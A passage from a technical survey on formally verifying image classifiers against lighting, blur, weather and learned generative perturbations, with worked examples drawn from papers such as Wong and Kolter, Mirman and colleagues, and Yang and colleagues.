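Light rarely changes by the same amount across a scene. In *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers*, Henriksen, Hammernik and colleagues (2021) let it vary smoothly by multiplying each pixel by a factor that depends on its position, called a bias field. A simple bias field is 1 + au, where u runs from −1 at the left edge of the image to 1 at the right. With a = 0.4, a pixel of 0.5 becomes 0.3 at the left edge and 0.7 at the right, roughly as if the light came from the right. Because the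 photograph is fixed, the result is linear in a, so a layer in front of the classifier can compute it. Their tool analysed networks with up to 11 million parameters and 6.5 million ReLUs, including ones trained on ImageNet (a large collection of photographs) and on medical scans.

Interval arithmetic loses the links between pixels here too. For any *a* between −0.4 and 0.4, the two edge pixels sum to 1, but intervals allow both to be 0.7 at once. *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2023) found that intervals often give very loose bounds for bias fields. Training with a method that tracks such links gave up to 31% higher certified robustness than training with intervals, and better accuracy.

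A smooth field can represent a gradual fall-off in light but not the shadow of a lamp post, because the shadow has a sharp edge and its position depends on the sun and the shape of the scene.

### Blur

Camera shake and dirt on the lens blur an image by spreading each point of light over neighbouring pixels. A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, using a small grid of weights called a kernel. Randomized smoothing can certify networks against some kinds of blur at a stated confidence, but a proof that holds with certainty requires the blur to be written in a form that a verifier accepts.

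An earlier method by Mziou-Sallami and Adjed covers every kernel of a given size whose weights lie between 0 and 1. It lets each pixel range independently between the darkest and brightest pixels nearby. This ignores that one kernel applies to the whole image, so the resulting set of images is very large. *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels* (Brückner and Lomuscio, 2025) reports rerunning this method on four groups of networks without proving robustness in any case. In nearly every case, the enlarged set contained a counterexample.

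Blur can be written as a formula by fixing its type and varying its strength z from 0 to 1. For example, diagonal camera shake over three pixels gives the central pixel a weight of 1 − 2z/3 and its two diagonal neighbours z/3 each. If the central pixel is 0.3 and the neighbours are 0.9 and 0.3, the blurred central pixel is 0.3 + 0.2z. Every blurred pixel is linear in z, so the blur becomes a layer whose only input is z.

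This worked on ResNet18, a standard classifier with 11.7 million parameters. The verifier resolved every query without timing out on 50 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images. It proved 32 of them safe against a 3 × 3 averaging blur up to full strength, and 10 against a 9 × 9 blur, which is severe on an image 32 pixels wide. Sharpening did much less harm, and the verifier proved 40 images safe at the 9 × 9 size.

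The linear formula makes intermediate levels of blur unrealistic. At z = 0.5, the layer produces an equal mix of the sharp photograph and the fully blurred one. A real shake of half the length would spread the light over fewer pixels and leave no sharp copy underneath. Each certificate therefore covers one length of shake exactly, and other lengths need separate proofs. It also covers the intermediate mixes, which a moving camera would not normally produce.

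Sometimes the accurate formula is available but contains operations that current verifiers do not support. In *veriFIRE* (2026), a case study of an industrial wildfire detector, the manufacturer's blur formula had this problem, so the researchers trained a small network to imitate it and placed that network in front of the detector. The small network's four inputs are two position offsets, the amount of blur and the brightness of the target. The researchers judged the imitation error negligible compared with the sensor's noise. Strictly, though, the proof covers the manufacturer's formula only if the specification allows for that error.

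### Bounding every view of a scene

All these formulas alter a flat photograph, which contains no distances. Abstract rendering instead starts from a three-dimensional reconstruction. A Gaussian-splat scene represents a place as many soft-edged coloured blobs, called Gaussians, which software fits to many photographs of the place. To draw a view, a renderer projects the Gaussians onto the camera's image plane, computes how opaque each one is at each pixel, and blends their colours from front to back.

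*Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) replaces each of these steps with linear lower and upper bounds. A range of camera positions then yields one "abstract image", which gives a lowest and a highest colour for each pixel and contains every view from that range. A verifier can use the abstract image as the input set for a classifier.

Sorting the Gaussians by depth was particularly difficult. Suppose two white Gaussians have opacities of 0.8 and 0.5, and the first is always one metre nearer the camera, but the camera's distance from the pair is uncertain. The correct brightness is 0.8 + (1 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 0.9. If the method bounds each depth separately, the two ranges overlap, so the method must allow for either order, and it can only bound the brightness between 0.6 and 1.2. Li and colleagues therefore compare the Gaussians in pairs. The two depths always differ by one metre,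 so the order is certain and the bound is exactly 0.9.

Their version handled scenes with more than 750,000 Gaussians. A second paper with the same main title, *Abstract Rendering* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025), handles a million and adds neural radiance fields, which store a scene in a neural network instead of in Gaussians. The images are small, at most 200 pixels on a side. Bounding all views from a camera that shifts by 2 metres in a street with trees took about four minutes at 72 × 72 pixels.

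The precision of the bounds is less clear. In that street scene, the lower and upper bounds on a pixel's colour were 0.27 apart on average, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1.73. In images sampled from the same range of positions, the average gap between a pixel's lowest and highest colour was 0.06. The abstract of Ji and colleagues' paper reports an over-approximation error of up to 3%, but many of the gaps in the paper's results are wider than that figure suggests. Some looseness is inevitable because the method bounds each pixel separately and ignores how neighbouring pixels vary together.

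Ji and colleagues used the bounds to certify a classifier while the camera circled an aircraft. They cut the circle into 62,832 arcs and proved the classifier correct on 74.5% of them in about 19 hours. Sampling found no errors on 96.0% of the arcs. For a truck, the proven share was 31.9%, and sampling found no errors on 71.8%.

Neither paper covers weather or a moving light source, and no follow-up paper seems to. Li and colleagues varied the colour, position and opacity of two trees, and Ji and colleagues varied hue and saturation across whole scenes. These changes do not move shadows. The colours in a reconstruction combine the surface's own colour with the light that fell on it in the photographs, so moving the sun would require separating the two.

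Fog looks more feasible because the reconstruction supplies the distances that a single photograph lacks, and the fog equation needs little beyond an exponential, which the method can already bound. The guarantee would still assume, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge, that the reconstruction matches the real place. It would also apply only to places that someone had photographed from many sides.

### How much a simplified proof is worth

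Each of these certificates holds exactly, but only for a simplified model of the world. How much the simplification matters depends on the image. Uniform haze is a poor model for a street, where distant buildings should fade before nearby cars, but a better one for a tightly cropped traffic sign, which is flat and almost all at one distance.

Even for a sign, the fog density that ε represents depends on the distance to the sign, which has to be supplied separately. One sign in the *DeepCert* experiments was certified for haze up to ε = 0.623. If visibility is defined as the distance at which 5% of the light gets through, the fog equation gives a visibility of about 31 metres if the sign is 10 metres away and 184 metres if it is 60 metres away.

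Such proofs can still be worthwhile because they expose weaknesses that accuracy and noise tests miss. On three small networks that classify handwritten digits, Brückner and Lomuscio proved 36 of 45 cases safe against the longest vertical shake, but only 16 and 13 against shakes along the two diagonals. An engineer could respond by adding diagonal blur to the training data. A believable counterexample is also useful even when the formula is crude.

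The results can also change which network an engineer should prefer. For one speed-limit sign, Paterson and colleagues found that the network that withstood three times as much pixel noise failed at a lower level of haze. In their tests without proofs, the sign classifier with the best accuracy on clear images, 98.8%, was less accurate than its closest rival once ε passed about 0.7. The rival was also better under changes of contrast, while another network did fairly well under haze but badly under changes of contrast. A ranking for one formula may therefore not hold for another formula or for real fog. Paterson and colleagues did not check theirs against photographs taken in real haze.

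## How a model of weather or lighting is learned from images

When there is no known formula for the variation model G(x, z), researchers train a neural network on photographs to serve as the model. Two papers from 2020 set out the main ways of doing this, which require different kinds of photographs. Robey and colleagues use two separate collections, such as signs in clear weather and other signs in snow, while Wong and Kolter use pairs of images of the same scene in both conditions.

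### Three kinds of generative model

Both methods build on generative models, which are networks that produce new images resembling their training data. One kind, the variational autoencoder, grew out of the autoencoder, which is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short code, and the decoder is trained with it to rebuild the original image from that code. A random code usually decodes to nonsense, because this training doesn't control where the useful codes lie. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder returns a normal distribution of codes instead of a single code, and training penalises distributions that stray far from a reference distribution. The useful codes then cluster in a known region, and most codes from that region decode to plausible images.

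A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator classifies images as real or generated. Training rewards the generator when the discriminator classifies its images as real. This tends to give sharp images, but a GAN can leave out whole kinds of image as long as the ones it does produce look real.

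Diffusion models, the basis of most current image generators, start from pure noise and gradually turn it into an image, running the same large network at each step.

### Two unmatched collections

Robey and colleagues call their two image collections domain A (for example, traffic signs in clear weather) and domain B (signs in snow). Training G requires neither labels nor the same sign in both domains. The images in the two domains have distributions P_A and P_B. The goal is for G(x, z) to follow P_B when x comes from P_A and z comes from a simple distribution, such as a uniform one. Training reduces the distance between the distribution of G's outputs and P_B.

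This goal is too weak by itself. A generator that ignored x and returned a random snowy photograph would meet it perfectly, even though it might turn a stop sign into a speed-limit sign. To tie the output to the input, the researchers used MUNIT, an existing image translator that combines two autoencoders with two GANs. Its encoder splits an image into a content code, which should describe the sign and its surroundings, and a nuisance code, which should describe the weather. To add snow, the system keeps the content code of the clear photograph, replaces the nuisance code with a new z, and decodes the result. Varying z should then vary the snow from a dusting to a blizzard.

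The code z has two numbers for small images, such as handwritten digits, and eight for traffic signs and ImageNet photographs. Each number lies between −1 and 1. Robey and colleagues wanted z to be long enough to capture the variation but short enough to search. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so the learned perturbation set is a surface of at most eight dimensions in a space of 150,528. Eight numbers can set the amount and style of the snow but cannot place thousands of flakes independently.

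With G fixed, the classifier's weights w solve

min over w of the average over (x, y) of [ max over z of ℓ(G(x, z), y; w) ],

where ℓ measures the classifier's error on an image with label y. This is robust training, as with pixel noise, but against the worst weather that G can produce. One of the three training algorithms draws several sets of random codes and keeps the set with the highest error, another follows the gradient of the error with respect to z, and the last simply trains on random codes. The two that rely on random codes generally gave more robust classifiers than the gradient search, the opposite of the usual finding for pixel noise.

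The gains in accuracy were often large. In one experiment, G learned from images of traffic signs with no snow and with fairly light snow (level 2 of 5). A classifier trained on clear signs altered by G then labelled 70.7% of signs correctly in the heaviest snow, compared with 60.9% after ordinary training on labelled images from both snow conditions. For haze, the figures were 70.1% and 47.5%. On ImageNet-C, the method raised accuracy in snow from 20.9% to 31.1%, but in fog it reached 24.6%, below the 29.1% of a rival technique that mixes generic image distortions.

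But software generated much of this weather. ImageNet-C consists of artificially corrupted photographs, and Robey and colleagues illustrate the traffic-sign collection with one photograph at all six levels of snow, which implies that the snow is digital. In these cases G learned to imitate a program that draws snow, which may be easier than imitating real snow.

Their most direct evidence on the quality of G comes from photographs of house numbers with low and high contrast. They saved copies of G after 10, 100, 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 training steps and used each copy to train classifiers, with five trials per copy. After 10 steps, G produced random noise, and the classifiers scored about the same on high-contrast images as one trained without G (55.9%). Accuracy rose as G improved. After 4,000 steps, G changed the contrast while keeping the digits intact. In the main experiment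 on the same task, this training method reached 74.3%.

So a better generator makes a more robust classifier, at least for changes in contrast, which a formula can describe. The experiment does not show how good a generator has to be. Robey and colleagues admit that nothing guarantees realism, and they leave open how to make generative models reliable on new data.

### Matched pairs

Wong and Kolter train a conditional variational autoencoder on pairs (x, x̃), where x̃ is an altered version of x. The encoder receives both images and returns a normal distribution of codes with mean μ(x, x̃) and spread σ(x, x̃). A prior network receives only x and returns a second normal distribution of codes, with mean μ(x) and spread σ(x). The decoder G receives x and a code z and is trained to reproduce x̃. Since the decoder already has x, the code only needs to describe the change.

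Training maximises

E[log p(x̃ | x, z)] − KL.

The first term is an average over the encoder's codes and rewards accurate reproduction of x̃. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution lies from the prior's. This penalty is what makes the model usable on a new photograph, for which no x̃ exists and only the prior network can run. Without it, the encoder could put the code for fog anywhere, and nobody would know where to look for it. The learned perturbation set is the image of a ball around the prior's mean:

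S(x) = {G(x, μ(x) + σ(x)·u) : ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε}.

To choose ε, the researchers ran the encoder on held-out pairs and took the distance of the farthest mean it returned.

In this construction, the error for the first quality measure, the necessary subset property, is the smallest distance between G(x, z) and x̃ over all codes z in the ball. The second measure, sufficient likelihood, holds at level δ if the average of p(x̃ | x, z) over random codes z in the ball is at least δ.

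Wong and Kolter prove that good training leads to the necessary subset property. Let m be the number of colour values in an image and k the length of the code. Suppose that for a pair (x, x̃) the trained model achieves

E[log p(x̃ | x, z)] ≥ R and KL ≤ ½(K₁ + … + K_k),

where ½Kᵢ bounds the divergence in the i-th entry of the code. Choose any α between 0 and 1, and let r be the radius of the ball that holds a share 1 − α of a standard k-dimensional normal distribution. Theorem 1 states that some code z satisfies both

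‖(z − μ(x))/σ(x)‖₂ ≤ Br + √(K₁ + … + K_k) and

‖G(x, z) − x̃‖₂² ≤ −(2R + m log 2π)/(1 − α).

B depends on the Kᵢ and approaches 1 as they shrink. The first inequality gives a radius ε that is large enough, and the second bounds the distance between the real image and the nearest image in S(x).

The proof starts from R, a lower bound on the average of log p(x̃ | x, z). The model treats x̃ as G(x, z) plus normal noise of variance 1 in every colour value, so log p(x̃ | x, z) equals −½‖G(x, z) − x̃‖₂² − ½m log 2π. The average squared error is therefore at most D = −(2R + m log 2π). Suppose D = 4 and α = ½. If every code in the central half of the encoder's distribution had a squared error above 8, that half alone would push the average above 4, so at least one code there must have a squared error of 8 or less.

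That code lies near the encoder's mean, but S(x) is centred on the prior's mean. A small KL keeps the two means within √(K₁ + … + K_k) of each other, measured in units of the prior's spread, and keeps the encoder's spread below B times the prior's. Adding the distances gives the radius in the theorem. With a code of two numbers and K₁ = K₂ = 0.02, r is 1.18, B is 1.10 and the radius is about 1.5. (The appendix of the paper omits the factor ½ in front of the Kᵢ, but the proof needs it.)

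The lighting model has a code of 256 numbers and an average KL divergence of 65.8 on test pairs. For a pair with that divergence and α = ½, r is about 16 and the square root is at least 11.5, so the theorem requires a radius above 27. Wong and Kolter used a radius of 17, so whether their set comes close to real images has to be measured rather than inferred from the theorem.

### Measured errors and robust accuracy

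For CIFAR-10 they used 12 artificial corruptions at the highest severity, including snow, frost and fog, and reported an average error of 0.005 on test images. For lighting they used real photographs of about a thousand scenes, each under 25 different lightings, and reported 0.006. The CIFAR-10 figure is an estimate from the encoder, while the lighting figure comes from a gradient search over the ball. The gradient search also gives 0.006 for CIFAR-10.

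These are mean squared errors per colour value, with values from 0 to 1. An error of 0.006 is a root-mean-square difference of 0.077, or about 20 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. The noise balls in standard verification problems often allow a change of only two steps. By that standard, a real image lies on average well outside S(x), even at the best code. The errors are larger with a random code, at 0.029 for the corruptions and 0.049 for lighting.

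Wong and Kolter then trained CIFAR-10 classifiers in four ways and attacked each by searching the ball for a code that causes an error. The last two columns give the percent accuracy under this attack for two radii of the ball.

| Training | Clean images | Corrupted images | Attack, ε = 3.9 | Attack, ε = 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 67.0 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| On the corrupted images | 90.6 | 87.7 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
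| On random outputs of G | 94.5 | 90.5 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
| On worst-case outputs of G | 94.6 | 90.3 | 66.1 | 55.6 |

Training on G's outputs helped even on the ordinary corrupted images, perhaps because G can blend corruptions, which gives more variety than the 12 originals. The ε = 10.2 column is the relevant one for weather, because a code's distance from the centre depends on the type of corruption, and a ball of radius 5 is too small to include snow, frost or fog. At ε = 3.9, the attacks mostly involve milder changes such as defocus blur and JPEG compression.

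In the lighting experiment, a network had to label every pixel with its material, such as fabric or plastic.

| Training | Test photographs | Attack, ε = 7.35 | Attack, ε = 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed lighting | 37.2 | 26.3 | 14.9 |
| On all the real lightings | 45.2 | 38.0 | 27.1 |
| On random outputs of G | 41.5 | 35.5 | 24.7 |
| On worst-case outputs of G | 41.7 | 39.4 | 35.4 |

Here, training with G helps only under attack, and the attack uses the same G. On the real photographs, training on real lightings worked best. At the full radius, the attacks also begin to cast dark shadows over objects, and it is doubtful whether a network should still recognise a material that is hardly visible. The attack figures are not certificates, but Wong and Kolter also certified some of their networks by randomized smoothing, at a stated confidence.

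### What each kind of data costs

Each team calls the other's variations simple and its own more complex or more challenging. In practice, the approaches differ in the data they need. Unmatched collections are easy to collect because any two sets of photographs can be used. Pairs require someone to photograph the same scene twice. This is feasible for lighting, because a photographer can leave the camera in place and change the lamps. It is harder for weather, because cars move and trees lose their leaves between a clear day and a snowy one.

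A few altered versions of each image may be enough, though. Wong and Kolter trained models on handwritten digits that they had rotated, scaled and shifted. The model trained with one altered version of each digit came as close to the test images as the model trained with an unlimited number.

A simulator can produce exact pairs of images that show the same scene in different conditions. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) describes recording the position of every vehicle and pedestrian in the driving simulator CARLA, then replaying the scene in fog, in rain and at night. The paper calls this practically impossible with real sensors. A diffusion model then makes CARLA's artificial-looking images more realistic and adds snow, which the simulator lacks. Only the simulated images match exactly, because the diffusion model can alter details when it redraws them.

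With either kind of data, G can also learn to change things unrelated to the weather. With unmatched collections, any consistent difference between the two can end up in the nuisance code. If most of the snowy photographs show country roads, G may learn to remove buildings when it adds snow. With pairs, the code can also capture anything else that changed between the two exposures, such as a parked car that left before it snowed. These unrelated changes matter more for a certificate than for training. If G turns a 30 sign into an 80 sign for some z, the specification requires the answer "30" for an image that shows 80, and a classifier that reads signs correctly will fail it.

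Paired images also make it possible to measure the approximation error, which compares G's output with a real x̃. Unmatched collections contain no x̃ for a given x, so Robey and colleagues could judge their generators only by how the images looked and how well the resulting classifiers performed.

### Weather editors in 2025 and 2026

Diffusion models have made the images far more convincing. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) used 40 photographs taken from a car on clear days. They had four commercial or open image editors add fog, rain, snow or darkness from written instructions, and ran the same photographs through two software libraries that apply fixed rules. They used three vision-language models to check whether each result looked real and kept the scene's content.

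The judges accepted 94.8% of the results from the best editor, Alibaba's Qwen, and 26.3% of those from the better library. The libraries did respectably only in fog, with over 60%. Real photographs of rain and snow scored 93.3% and 91.7% on realism alone, so the best edits were about as convincing as real weather. Another editor, Flux, scored only 17.6% at night, apparently because it made the scenes too dark.

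When the libraries failed, it was almost always because their images looked artificial. The better editors mostly failed by changing the content, which was the only fault in 74.0% of the rejected edits from OpenAI's model and 66.7% of those from Qwen. Given the overall rejection rates, about one in ten verdicts on OpenAI's edits and one in thirty on Qwen's were rejections for altered content alone. Even a small share of altered scenes is a problem for a certificate. However, the judges often disagreed with one another, no human checked their verdicts, and newer editors may do better.

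In *RealWeather*, Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026) address both realism and content in video. They start from a driving world model, a network trained to generate plausible footage from a car. They consider it impractical to collect real video pairs at scale, so they make pairs that always have a real video as the target and an artificial one as the input.

In the first round, an image editor removes the snow from the opening frame of a real snowy video, and a second generator applies the clear look to the remaining frames. The model learns to recover the real snowy video from this artificial clear one. It then adds snow to real clear videos, and the resulting pairs are used to train a reverse model that removes snow. The reverse model makes more natural clear versions of the real snowy videos, which replace the first artificial inputs. A vision-language model rated the realism of the results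 at 4.99 out of 5, up from 4.47 after the first round alone. The best competing system scored 4.82.

Manufactured pairs also miss some effects of real weather. When the image editor removes fog, it is instructed to leave plain sky where the fog hid the background rather than invent buildings. This is sensible, but the first-round pairs therefore probably contain few buildings that are completely hidden by fog, as buildings often are in real fog.

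Ning and colleagues added a further stage of training to stop the model from altering the scene. Another network outlined the lane markings, vehicles and pedestrians in the input and output videos, and the training rewarded the model according to how well the outlines overlapped. The researchers ran this stage without weather instructions, because snow can legitimately hide a lane marking. The average overlap, defined as the shared area divided by the combined area, rose from 0.54 to 0.69, which left an average of nearly a third of the combined area unmatched.

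Other evaluations test only whether an image fits a general description of the weather. *FrozenDrive* (2026), which generates driving scenes at night and in rain and snow, scores its images by how well they match 100 sentences about the weather. A high score means that an image looks like snow in general, but it doesn't show whether the particular street in the image would look like that in snow.

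### Why verifiers struggle with them

The features that make these generators convincing also make them hard to verify. Wong and Kolter's decoder for CIFAR-10 has one fully connected layer and ten convolutional layers, and it runs once per image. The model behind *RealWeather* has 2 billion parameters, about 180 times as many as the largest classifier in the bias-field experiments. Those experiments also used a very simple formula for the light, which made verification easier.

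Repetition makes this worse. *RealWeather* learns a velocity f, the direction that leads from a clean video towards pure noise. Generation starts from pure noise at time t = 1 and moves against f until t = 0, which in practice means many small steps of the form

z ← z − h·f(z),

where h is the step size. A verifier has to treat each step as another copy of the network, with its own unstable neurons, and the over-approximation from one step becomes the input to the next.

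The bounds can loosen quickly even when z is a single number. Suppose f(z) = z, h = 0.1, and z starts between −1 and 1. Each step multiplies z by 0.9, so after 50 steps the true range is about ±0.005. Interval arithmetic treats z and f(z) as unrelated, so it widens the range by a factor of 1.1 at every step and ends at about ±117. Verifiers that track linear dependencies would compute the exact range in this example, but the real f is a large nonlinear network, so they would introduce some looseness at every step.

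It is also unclear which inputs the specification should range over. Robey and colleagues choose the weather with at most eight numbers between −1 and 1. *RealWeather* starts from a block of random numbers as large as the compressed video, and the user chooses the weather in words. A ball of radius ε around a sentence has no obvious meaning. Nobody seems to have published a proof that a classifier's prediction stays the same for all the outputs of a diffusion-based weather editor.

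## Certificates along a line in a learned space

The most convincing weather generators are too large for current verifiers, but a smaller generator becomes manageable if the specification covers only one path through its latent codes. Let z₀ be the code for a clear view of a scene and z₁ the code for the same view in snow. The codes on the straight line between them are

z(s) = (1 − s)z₀ + s·z₁, with s from 0 to 1,

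and the specification requires the classifier to give the same answer for the image at every s.

Uniform haze also gives a line, but in pixel space. Mixing a clear and a snowy photograph in the same way would make every flake partly transparent. A generator instead turns the straight line of codes into a curve of images. If it has learned snow well, the images halfway along show lighter snow.

### Following the path exactly

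A network made of linear layers and ReLUs is piecewise linear, so it maps a straight line of inputs to a chain of straight pieces. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) finds these pieces with an algorithm called ExactLine. A linear layer keeps each piece straight, and a ReLU layer bends a piece only where some neuron's input crosses zero. That input changes linearly along the piece, so if its values at the two ends are a and b, with opposite signs, it crosses zero a fraction a/(a − b) of the way along. ExactLine cuts the piece there and passes the parts to the next layer. At the output, the class scores are linear on every piece, so a classifier that is correct at both ends of a piece is correct all along it.

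Take an image of two pixels, both 0.2 in clear weather, and let the generator be

x₁ = 0.2 + 0.6s and x₂ = 0.2 + ReLU(1.2s − 0.6).

Snow whitens the first pixel steadily but reaches the second only after s = 0.5, and both pixels end at 0.8. The classifier has one neuron, h = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.12), and classifies the image correctly when its margin, m = 0.15 − h, is positive.

The input of the generator's ReLU runs from −0.6 to 0.6 and crosses zero at s = 0.5, so the first cut is there. Over the first half of the path, the input of the classifier's neuron rises from −0.12 to 0.18 and crosses zero 40% of the way through that half, at s = 0.2. Over the second half it falls back to −0.12 and crosses zero at s = 0.8. The three cuts give four pieces with the following ends.

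| s | x₁ | x₂ | Margin m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Because m is linear between the rows, the classifier is wrong exactly where s lies between 0.45 and 0.55. Tests at s = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 would therefore find no error. Certifying the cross-fade between the two end images would not reveal the error either, because the two pixels are always equal in a cross-fade and the margin stays at 0.15.

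A line is easy to analyze because it has only one dimension. Each neuron can cut a straight piece at most once, so a layer of d neurons turns one piece into at most d + 1. Over l layers, the number of pieces grows at most in proportion to dˡ. In a region with many dimensions, one layer may produce 2ᵈ pieces, one for each combination of active and inactive neurons. Even dˡ is very large for a deep network, but Sotoudeh and Thakur found that most neurons never change sign along a given line, and their algorithm often finished within seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. On a network for avoiding aircraft collisions, the algorithm found a stretch of "strong left" advice, inside a range of "weak left", that a plot of sampled points had missed.

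### Merging pieces into boxes

Generators bend the path far more than classifiers do, and better generators tend to produce more pieces. The verifier in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) therefore follows only part of the path exactly. Before each convolutional layer, it replaces short neighbouring pieces with boxes, each of which records a lowest and highest value for every neuron. It propagates the boxes with interval arithmetic and keeps the longer pieces exact. The verifier is called ApproxLine in the preprint and GenProve in the published version, *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021).

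Each piece or box also has a weight, the fraction of the original path that it represents. The weights give bounds on the probability of a correct answer when s is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The lower bound is the total weight of the exact pieces where the classifier is correct and the boxes that contain only correct answers. The upper bound adds the weight of every other box that contains at least one correct answer, because the images that box represents could lie anywhere inside it.

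In the two-pixel example, suppose the verifier boxes the last piece, from s = 0.8 to 1. In this box, x₁ ranges from 0.68 to 0.80 and x₂ from 0.56 to 0.80. Their difference is at most 0.24, so h is at most 0.12 and the margin is at least 0.03. The whole box is therefore safe, and the verifier still obtains the exact probability of 0.9. If it boxes everything from s = 0.5 to 1, the box includes the point where x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0.2, which has a margin of −0.33, so half of the path is undecided. The correctly classified part of the other half makes up 0.45 of the path, so the verifier can only bound the probability between 0.45 and 0.95.

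Mirman and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, at 64 by 64 pixels. Their decoder had 74,128 neurons. A second network, with 24,676 neurons, classified each image by 40 attributes, such as baldness or a moustache. For 100 pairs of photographs with the same attributes, they computed lower and upper bounds on the fraction of the path between the two codes where the attributes stayed the same. The average gap between the bounds was under 0.002, and the calculation took less than 30 seconds. Exact tracking often ran out of graphics memory. Random sampling often reached the 60-second limit before matching this precision, and its bounds would have held only at 99.99% confidence.

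Verification with zonotopes, which enclose all the images in a single convex set, did not prove any properties. A convex set that contains two images also contains their pixel-by-pixel average. If the images show the same head facing left and facing right, their average shows the two faces overlaid, and a verifier restricted to convex sets has to prove the property for that image too.

In one experiment, the path ran from the code of a photograph to the code of its mirror image, and the decoder drew the head turning from one side to the other. Mirman and colleagues proved that at least 32 of the 40 attributes stayed the same throughout the turn. In another experiment, they added a moustache by moving the code in the direction that separates faces with moustaches from those without. Thirty attributes provably stayed the same, including "bald" and "young". The attribute "no beard" kept its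 original value along between 83.522% and 83.528% of the path.

These bounds are very precise, but they describe the detector and the decoder together. The "no beard" output may change because the detector confuses moustaches with beards, or because the decoder draws some beard along with the moustache. The percentage is also a share of the distance between codes. If a snow generator goes from a dusting to a blizzard within a tenth of its path, a 10% chance of error might include all the moderate snow. The face experiments do not address this problem because they did not require knowing how common each head angle is.

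### Requirements on the generator

A straight line between two codes may change several things at once, and the images along it may not be realistic. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) gives examples from StyleGAN2, an image generator, where images partway along a straight line have warped shapes, deformed textures and no clear class. A certifier who wants to prove something about snow alone needs a generator whose codes are better organised.

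Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, criticise the interpolations of Mirman and colleagues and propose GCERT, a framework that requires two properties of the latent space. The first is independence, which means that moving in one direction should change one feature of the image and leave the others alone, so that adding fog does not also remove cars. The second is continuity, which means that the image should change gradually as the latent code moves. A ReLU generator is always continuous in the mathematical sense, but it can still go from almost no fog to dense fog within a tiny step. If the fog changes more evenly, a range of codes corresponds to a usable range of fog.

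Once a direction v has these properties, the specification is again a line, z + sv, with s between 0 and a chosen limit. GCERT can pass it to a verifier that is exact, one that over-approximates, or one that bounds probabilities. Yuan and colleagues say that exact certification takes a moderate amount of computation. Besides weather, they apply the method to artistic styles and to changes such as opening or closing the eyes in a portrait.

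The weather results cover rain and fog on 500 driving images and rely on AI2, an earlier verifier that over-approximates, so a failed proof is inconclusive. Checking a path takes less computation than checking a larger region, but the certifier has to collect suitable images and train a new generator for each kind of weather.

### Rotating an embedding

In *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026) avoid training a generator by describing the change in words. Their method applies to CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns images and captions into vectors of length 1, called embeddings, in a shared space. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the photograph's embedding with those of captions such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of a samosa", and picks the caption with the highest cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is the cosine of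 the angle between two embeddings, which equals their inner product because both have length 1.

The certifier writes one caption for the starting condition and one for the target, for example "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". Their embeddings span a plane. Yang and colleagues split the photograph's embedding into a part inside this plane and a part perpendicular to it. They rotate the first part towards the target and leave the second unchanged. If e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular directions of length 1 in the plane, r is the length of the part inside it and w is the perpendicular part, the path is

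v(φ) = r(cos φ · e₁ + sin φ · e₂) + w,

where the angle φ sets the strength of the change. The path is an arc, so every point on it still has length 1, as CLIP requires.

The difference between two class scores along this arc always has the form

m(φ) = A cos φ + B sin φ + C,

with three constants that follow directly from the embeddings. Ordinary trigonometry gives the angles at which it is zero. Suppose A = 0.06, B = −0.08 and C = 0.02, and the path runs from 0° to 60°. The margin starts at 0.08 and reaches zero at about 48.4°, so the original class beats this rival over the first 81% of the path. Repeating the calculation for every pair of classes gives all the intervals on which the label stays the same. The result is exact even though CLIP's image encoder is a large transformer, because the encoder runs only once, on the original photograph, and the certificate doesn't involve it after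 that.

Yang and colleagues' photograph of gyoza kept its label as the strength of the target "triangular" rose to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, and then the label changed to "samosa". With the target "soft", the label changed to "dumplings" at 0.63. The same procedure could use the phrases "a photo of a stop sign" and "a photo of a stop sign in snow", without any photographs of snow.

But the method never makes an image of the triangular gyoza. It certifies a path of embeddings, and the embeddings of real photographs of triangular gyoza may not lie on that path. To connect the path to real photographs, Yang and colleagues assume that cosine similarity to a caption measures how strongly an image has the property the caption describes. They also need rotation in the plane to change only that property. The perpendicular part w does not change, but the geometry does not guarantee that w contains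 everything a person would consider unrelated to the property.

Yang and colleagues partly allow for this with a margin of error δ. If u and u′ are the caption embeddings of the predicted class and a rival, moving the image embedding by at most δ changes the difference between their scores by at most δ‖u − u′‖. The label therefore stays the same within δ of any point on the arc where the predicted class outscores each rival by more than this bound. They tried a range of values for δ and sampled embeddings within that distance. In the certified intervals, the label almost always stayed the same. The theorem already implies this, so the test provides little evidence about photographs. Better evidence would require measuring δ on real changes, which they say would need further annotation and calibration.

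### Checks against images

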